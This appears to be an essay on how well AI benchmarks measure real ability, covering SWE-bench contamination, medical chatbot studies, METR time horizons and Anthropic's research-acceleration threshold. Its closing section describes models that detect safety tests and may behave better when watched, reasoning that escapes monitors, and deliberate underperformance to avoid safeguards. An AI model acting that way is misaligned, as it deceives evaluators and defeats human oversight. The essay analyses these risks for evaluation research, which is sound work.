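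Contamination means that a test's questions or answers are in a model's training data, and OpenAI had good evidence of it. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning named a setting that the tests required but the issue did not, along with the later version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced original fixes or descriptions for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced its description and the fix, a small correction to a rule that had let usernames end in a line break.

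OpenAI concluded that higher scores depended more and more on how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. That conclusion goes beyond its published evidence, because the recitations show that the models had seen some of the tasks but not how many points they gained from it. OpenAI also had an interest in dropping the benchmark, because Anthropic's models had led on it for most of its history. Still, the examples are specific enough for others to check, and the decision to stop using the scores seems right.

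In a risk assessment, tests that reject correct solutions make a model look less capable than it is, while contamination makes it look more capable. There is no reason to expect these two faults to cancel out.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of those tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some had tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, which is the fault that matters most to a buyer. Human reviewers chose this as the main problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark.

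### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Even a sound test checks only what the code does, but maintainers also care whether they can read and repair it later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models, without telling them the source of each change. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests, after adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency.

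That adjustment is large. METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and they would have merged only 68 percent of them. Like the doctors whose certificates Binet and Simon collected, experts looking at the same case did not reliably agree. METR therefore divided each model's result by the human one:

adjusted rate = share of the model's changes merged ÷ 0.68

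If 34 percent of a model's changes are merged, its adjusted rate is 50 percent. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores.

Some of the rejected changes were only badly written, but others didn't fix the bug or broke something else. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't do better work. Each had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also now more than a year old.

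METR also had maintainers review a few changes that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 issues. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. The results differ partly because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have bad tests, and because maintainers reject some changes that work. The sample of 27 issues is also small.

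METR's result matters a great deal to a company deciding how much work to give a coding model, but less to anyone judging how dangerous the model is. A model could run a harmful project alone without writing code that a maintainer finds pleasant to read, so only the changes that failed to work are evidence against its ability to work alone.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to test whether a project's maintainer would accept a change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of well-known projects spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote its grading criteria. Tests check some criteria, and a language model judges others, such as style. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other solution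 gets the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

In one FrontierCode task, the model had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines the old way. The user would have seen the same text, but the solution failed because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line. OpenAI had criticized Verified for rejecting working solutions, but FrontierCode does this deliberately, which makes sense if the aim is to predict what maintainers will merge.

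Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria, many of which a model has to infer from the surrounding code. Every model that Cognition ran on both versions did worse on the new one, but the two leaders lost far less than the rest:

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Points lost since 1.1 | Score on 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 | 54.6% |
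| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 22.7 | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 26.1 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 24.6 | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 | 44.2% |

Claude Opus 5.5 has the top score, 45.5 percent. The share of its changes that clear every blocker must be at least that high, because even an acceptable change can lose points for style. The score therefore does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5 percent of its changes.

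When Cognition launched its own model, SWE-2, in September, *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised that the model was within one point of the much more expensive Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1. A month later, on the new version of the benchmark, SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth of the eight models, and from about 5 points behind the leader to about 22. Cognition evidently did not design the new version to favor its own product. But a customer who bought SWE-2 because of the September figures would have had a poor idea of how it would do on larger jobs.

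Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them as OpenAI checked Verified. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info". *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail, including audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. A company could publish most of this for a private benchmark without releasing the tasks.

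### The case for OpenAI's use

OpenAI said from the start that it used SWE-bench as "one of several evaluations" of autonomy. It also published its reviewers' ratings and audited the benchmark again when progress slowed. For most of the eighteen months before OpenAI gave up on Verified, the scores were a reasonable measure of whether models were getting better at programming. The setup was realistic, as Epoch AI argued in an earlier article, and METR's maintainers accepted far more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

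Using several evaluations makes a risk assessment more reliable only if the evaluations have different flaws. Like Verified, SWE-Bench Pro took its tasks from the histories of software projects, and many of its tests had the same faults, so a company that used both would have counted some of the same errors twice. Neither benchmark provides evidence about what a model would do without a task description or what harm could follow, so OpenAI's other evaluations had to supply it.

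Low scores were probably the most useful to OpenAI. A model that fixes 2 percent of such bugs, even with a good scaffold, is unlikely to run a long software project by itself. A score of 80 percent is harder to interpret, because a model could reach it whether or not it could work for days without help.

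## Medical exam benchmarks and chatbots that advise patients

Each SWE-bench task gives the model a written description of the bug. A medical exam question provides even more of what the model needs by describing the patient, giving the test results, and listing the possible answers. Researchers have long used such questions to compare language models. Developers have also cited scores on these questions, and later scores on more realistic medical tests, as evidence that a chatbot can do part of a doctor's job.

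### Exam questions as a benchmark

The most widely used medical exam benchmark is MedQA. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced this set of about 61,000 questions from medical licensing exams and practice tests in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Of these, 12,723 are in English. In one question, a 27-year-old man has pain when urinating and has recently had unprotected sex in Cancún. The test-taker sees his temperature, blood pressure and urine results and must choose the most likely cause. The answer is chlamydia, and the wrong choices include lupus and tuberculosis. Each English question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. The best system in 2020 scored 36.7 percent.

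Exam questions suited researchers because examiners had already settled the answers, a program could mark thousands of them in minutes, and older sets of questions had become too easy or needed only school-level knowledge. Jin and colleagues wanted to encourage systems that could find facts in textbooks and reason from them. They did not propose using the scores to decide whether a system could advise patients. *MedMCQA* (2022) added 194,000 questions from medical entrance exams, and *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, still includes both that set and Jin and colleagues' set.

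Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.2 percent on MedQA in late 2022, above the passing score of about 60, and its successor reached 86.5 percent a few months later. Google's researchers cautioned that Med-PaLM's answers were still worse than clinicians'.

Babylon, a British company whose app already served National Health Service patients, had been less careful. In June 2018 it announced that its chatbot had scored 81 percent on questions like those in the exam for new general practitioners, which had an average pass mark of 72 percent. Babylon said this showed that the chatbot's advice was on a par with doctors'. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, replied that no app could do what a general practitioner does.

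### What a pass means for a person

The Royal College had a point, because a licensing exam is only the last part of a long selection process. American candidates have spent years in medical school, where doctors watched them work with patients. Until 2020 they also had to question and examine actors playing patients, and medical schools now assess those skills. The written exam tests whether these candidates know enough medicine.

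In people, the abilities also tend to go together, because the same training teaches both. A graduate who can recognize pneumonia in a written case has usually learned to ask a patient about a cough. A model can learn from text to recognize pneumonia without learning to ask about a cough, and its exam score would be the same. The model may also have seen the exam questions in training, since Jin and colleagues took theirs from freely available websites.

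*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the part of a consultation that medical exams don't test, which is turning a worried person's account into a clear case. A chatbot has to do this with the patient, but in an exam question the writers have already done it for the model.

The bar exam caused a similar dispute in 2023, over a model that is now long out of date. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, at about the 90th percentile. A percentile depends on the norm group, and Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), compared the same score with several:

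| Compared with | Overall percentile | Essay percentile |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers in Illinois | about 90th | |
| July test takers in Illinois | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Many people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, so they are an easy group to beat. Martínez also doubted the essay marks, because the graders had not followed the official procedure. But GPT-4 cleared the pass mark in every state that used the exam, regardless of the comparison group. The larger problem is that the states set those pass marks for law graduates, so passing doesn't show whether a model can advise a client.

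### The Oxford study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether chatbots help people identify their own medical conditions. Andrew Bean, the first author, also led the 445-benchmark review that Branford and Kraft cite.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on what the patient should do in each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case. In late 2024 the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each up to two scenarios. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever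 they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the health service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models without any user:

| Model | Right action, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition came up in chats with users |
|---|---|---|---|
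| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. If chatbot users succeeded a third of the time, their odds were 1 to 2, or 0.5, which gives:

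control group's odds = 1.76 × 0.5 = 0.88, and 0.88 ÷ 1.88 ≈ 47%

The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. About 43 percent of all responses were right, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. Knowing what to do matters more to a patient than knowing the name of the illness, so the study is better evidence that the chatbots failed to help than that they did harm. The models alone were also mediocre at choosing what to do, averaging 56.3 percent correct, although they typically reached the passing standard on exam questions about the same conditions.

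### Where the right answer got lost

Some of the loss came from what users told the chatbot. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out important information. The user added symptoms later in only seven of those. As a result, a relevant condition came up in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, compared with more than nine tenths of the models' answers to the full text.

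The loss was larger between the chatbot's suggestions and the user's final answer. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Users' final lists were 38.7 percent correct, so users chose hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

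The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. This rule favors answers that name more conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. But the same rule applied to the control group, so it can't easily explain why people did better without the chatbots.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether exam questions would have predicted the result, using 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. On some topics a model scored above 80 percent while its users scored below 20 percent, and the two sets of scores were largely unrelated. This is good evidence that a high exam score on a topic doesn't ensure good advice on it. With only three models, the study can't show whether a model with a higher exam score would help patients more than one with a lower score.

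The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than the real participants, and did poorly on mostly different cases.

### What newer studies add

OpenAI replied that it has retired the model tested in the Oxford study and that its current models are much better at health questions, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The newer models surely know more medicine, but a lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem in the study.

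A chatbot that asks better questions can reduce the first loss. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app described their symptoms to one of five chatbots, all built on Gemini. Four chatbots interviewed the user and one let the user lead. Among participants who reported a doctor's diagnosis, the interviewing chatbots' lists of five possible conditions were on average about 28 percent more likely to include it than the user-led chatbot's. The chatbots' lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, though the clinicians couldn't ask questions. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), junior doctors and models both questioned a simulated patient. The doctors solved 48 percent of 60 hard cases and the models solved 27 percent.

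SymptomAI measured the chatbot's diagnosis, not the user's conclusion, so it offers little evidence about the second loss. That loss seems smaller for users with medical training. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. But even doctors don't use the models perfectly. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two trials in which AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors with AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone.

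### HealthBench and ChatGPT Health

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 partly because earlier benchmarks did not resemble real conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 scenarios. The model writes the next reply in a conversation, and another model checks the reply against criteria that doctors wrote for that case. Good features earn points and harmful ones lose them:

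score = points earned ÷ highest possible points

A doctor can therefore give a chatbot credit for asking about a missing symptom, which a multiple-choice exam can't do. But the conversation ends with the chatbot's reply, so the score doesn't depend on whether the user understands or follows the advice.

OpenAI has used these results much as Babylon used its exam score. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, it also released HealthBench Professional and said that GPT-5.4 beat doctors on it, even when the doctors had unlimited time and web access. By contrast, *MedPI* (2026), which presents another benchmark of conversations with patients, recommends using the benchmark to find a model's weaknesses and not to endorse a model for clinical use.

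OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench and launched it for the public in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms. In 52 percent of the emergency cases, it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to the emergency department.

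That figure comes from 64 responses to only four cases, two about asthma and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 other responses, which were about textbook emergencies such as stroke. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a serious weakness, but they did not show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

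The chatbot also had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the format on other models, because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia. On an asthma case the researchers added, three models recommended emergency care at most 24 percent of the time when they had to pick a letter, but every time when they could answer freely. On the four original emergency cases, the models did worse when they answered freely. They recommended too little urgency in 50 percent of free answers to a patient-style message, compared with 17 percent of responses in the original format. All the free answers that recommended too little urgency still told the patient to get care the same day.

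A rate that changes this much with the format is a poor estimate of how often patients will be harmed. Newer models still make such mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested them on respiratory cases. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, and Grok 4.1 did so in 11 of 50.

### Trials with real patients

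According to mivision (2026), Adam Mahdi, senior author on the Oxford study, wants medical chatbots to be tested with real users, the way new drugs are tested in clinical trials. Several teams have now run studies in clinics, with some encouraging results.

Google's AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients, had matched or beaten doctors in simulated consultations with actors. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) then had it talk to 100 patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 percent of cases, and the doctors watching never had to stop a conversation. Independent evaluators rated its diagnoses about as good as the clinic's, but its treatment plans as less practical. The simulations were therefore a reasonable guide to its diagnostic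 skill. The study had no control group, so it can't show that patients were better off.

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients or their companions at two hospitals in western China to see a specialist with or without first using a chatbot called PreA. The chatbot asked about symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations were 28.7 percent shorter for patients who used it on their own, and those patients found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Specialists rated PreA's reports much more useful than the control group's, but the control group's reports contained only the patient's age and sex. PreA ran on a small OpenAI model. The researchers had designed it with local patients and staff, and that probably mattered more than how well the model would do on an exam.

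The largest of these trials took place in Kenya, where a tool called AI Consult checks the notes of clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the tool used GPT-4o, one of the models that had failed to help the public in the Oxford study. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), from the clinic network Penda Health and OpenAI, had already studied the tool over 39,849 visits. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, according to Devex.

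Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed this with a randomized trial of 9,691 patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of their patients, compared with 2.0 percent of patients whose officers did not have the tool. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The tool may well help patients a little, but the trial was too small to confirm this. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. Few developers could afford a trial that large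 for every new model, so they will need cheaper tests to decide which systems are worth a trial.

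## METR's time horizons and companies' safety thresholds

Developers can't run a trial to find out whether a model would cause a catastrophe, as they can to find out whether a chatbot helps patients. They have to rely on tests and forecasts to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. METR, the nonprofit that had maintainers review SWE-bench solutions, publishes the best-known measure for this purpose, the time horizon. It measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks the model can do.

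### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon because benchmark scores were hard to relate to real work and benchmarks saturated too quickly to compare models released years apart. Its 170 tasks are mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out which of four file names is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. A task that takes a person nine minutes is to fix a bug in the input files for a simulation of molecules, and one that takes eight hours is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster.

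METR paid professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate it. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. The horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 50 percent, because the exponent is zero when t equals h.

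Suppose that a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6. The curve gives these predictions:

| Task length for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds four times out of five. The odds of success are then 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so an hour has to be halved 1.39 ÷ 0.6, or about 2.3, times, which gives about 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons.

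On the same curve, this model's 99 percent horizon is 18 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a different curve, on which a model has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. On that curve, the 80 percent horizon is 19 minutes and the 99 percent horizon is 52 seconds. There are too few results at very high success rates to show which curve fits better. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimated that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them broken. The audits of SWE-bench Verified suggest that such a set of tasks would be hard to build.

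A time horizon is much like a mental age, and it also depends on the norm group. METR's professionals were new to each task, as a freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A model with a two-hour horizon by the contractors' times would have a horizon of about 7 to 24 minutes by the maintainers' times.

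Binet's warning that the steps on his scale might not be equal applies here too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. Overall, the time a task takes humans predicted fairly well how hard it was for the models. But among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

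### From two seconds to 27 hours

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025. Over those six years, the best models' horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

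Estimates for single models have been very imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old tasks had become too easy for these models, and METR had human completion times for few of the long ones. Even in earlier years, the error was roughly a factor of two either way. With an error of that size, the true value behind "27 hours" could be anywhere between 13 and 54 hours.

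The growth rate is more reliable than any one model's figure, because an easy set of tasks raises every model's figure. But it describes only tasks that a program can mark. METR's latest tests also included work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

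### What METR warns against, and what people do with the chart

METR has been unusually plain about the measure's limits. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work alone for two hours, because when models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of about that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

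The horizon also varies with the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks. A model with an eight-hour horizon can't simply take over eight-hour jobs, because some are worth automating only if the model succeeds 98 percent of the time, and most depend on other people and on knowledge of earlier work.

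Some of the press ignored all this. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The length of the tasks AI could complete had doubled. Calling that "twice as good" is like calling a child with a mental age of eight twice as intelligent as one with a mental age of four.

Forecasters have mostly used the chart with more care. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available" for extrapolating to very capable AI. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this guess was much too low. METR reported a horizon of 27 hours in November, which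 is close to her first guess, though it was measured on different tasks.

The chart has also reached officials. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science of AI risks. Nguyen and Fithian credit the chart with encouraging calls to slow AI development, including from the US senator Bernie Sanders. These uses depend mainly on the growth rate, the part METR's researchers defend most firmly. They also depend on whether progress on tidy software tasks carries over to other work, which the researchers treat as an open question.

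Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's time horizons carry over badly to work inside companies. He compared extrapolations of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal use of AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. But he derived the extrapolated horizons from another index, and the result depends heavily on the choice of 80 percent. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of a little under three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

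A tenfold gap is still large, and other evidence is consistent with it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. These results are a good reason not to treat 27 hours as a measure of what a model can do in an office. They are weaker evidence against the trend, since models can improve quickly at messy work and still be far worse at it than at tidy work.

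### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company or a law requires extra safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one for AI that speeds up AI research. If models do much of the work of building their successors, AI abilities may grow faster than people can test them or prepare safeguards. Naam describes the threshold as the point at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. It applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a speed-up.

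At first, much of the argument was based on tests of current models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied on internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the models. METR (2026) did not think this evidence adequately supported the report's conclusion. The survey was small, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

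Anthropic's tests of AI research ability had a different problem. A commenter whom wunan quotes on the forum LessWrong noticed that all of them were close to saturation. Like SWE-bench Verified, the tests had been useful when models scored low. Once every model scored near the top, the tests could not rule anything out, and Anthropic had to rely on its employees' impressions of how much the models helped them.

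METR then examined Anthropic's internal data and published its results on November 5. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The first finding drew partly on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores on many benchmarks and showed the pace roughly doubling. But a rising score can't show what caused the rise, so METR needed evidence from inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted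 evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, quote METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and put the speed-up due to AI alone at 1.7 times. One gets the same figure by giving AI 80 percent of the one doubling, and METR's range can be treated in the same way:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7, 1.3^0.8 ≈ 1.2, 3^0.8 ≈ 2.4

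If the threshold is a doubling due to AI, it falls inside this range, and METR's evidence did not settle whether Anthropic had already crossed it. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless moved their forecast for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to 2027, largely because of this estimate. Their forecast may be right, but it now depends on evidence that almost nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check.

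Anthropic announced on November 10, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". So no model crossed a cut-off score on a test, and benchmarks probably mattered only indirectly, as one way of measuring the rate of progress.

A more direct measurement may be possible. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 ÷ 4.4). This result is much closer than a benchmark score to what the threshold is about. But it covers only one kind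 of task, and a company that speeds up one step of its research may just have to wait for the next.

### Models that suspect a test

Safety decisions also depend on how a model usually behaves, which a safety test may fail to show if the model knows it is being tested. Exams for people mostly avoid this problem. An intelligence test, for example, is meant to show the best a person can do, so it does little harm if the person knows it is a test.

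Models now often recognize that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell too.

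To see what this can do to a score, suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 percent of cases when it suspects a test and in 10 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96 percent of the time, evaluators will record:

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4%

In ordinary use, where the model seldom treats a task as a test, the rate would be close to 10 percent, about seven times the recorded 1.4 percent. Running more tests of the same kind would make the recorded rate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10 percent.

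AISI's 96 percent doesn't show that the model behaved better because of its suspicions. A model can wonder whether it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would, in which case the score is sound. But evaluators can't easily tell whether suspicion changed a model's behavior. They can look for suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but AISI also found that newer models solve more hard problems without writing their reasoning down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated.

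Tests of ability could also err in the opposite direction, by understating it. Like a child coached by their parents to seem backward, a model might fail on purpose to avoid extra safeguards, which would shorten the time horizon METR calculates.

### Acting before the tests are ready

People who want to act on such measures argue that validation is too slow. In May 2026 METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable, and it published results from harder tasks in late November. At one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would have grown more than threefold in between. A company that had waited for a better test would have had to make decisions about several generations of models without one. There is also no good criterion to validate against. Binet could check his scale against how children did in lessons, but checking a catastrophic-risk threshold against the outcome it is supposed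 to predict would require a catastrophe to occur.

Errors in the measure also matter less for planning than they seem to. If METR's horizons are ten times too long, models will reach any given level about 3.3 doublings later than METR's chart shows, because 2^3.3 is about 10. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a delay of about a year. If a government would need to prepare for automated research arriving in 2028, it should probably also prepare for it arriving in 2029.

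The same error would make a cut-off unworkable. If a rule had required new safeguards at a horizon of eight hours, METR could not have determined whether it applied to Opus 4.5, whose confidence interval ran from under two hours to over twenty. A fixed cut-off would also give companies a reason to train for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer's choice of what to train on could raise its models' horizons or avoid raising them, perhaps unintentionally.

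METR itself linked the time horizon to safety from the start, whereas other people later put Binet's scale and SWE-bench to new uses. Kwa and colleagues wrote in their first paper that companies had committed to basing safeguards on measured capabilities, and that this depended on reliable benchmarks. But their evidence was about a trend across many models, while a safety threshold applies to one company's models at one time.

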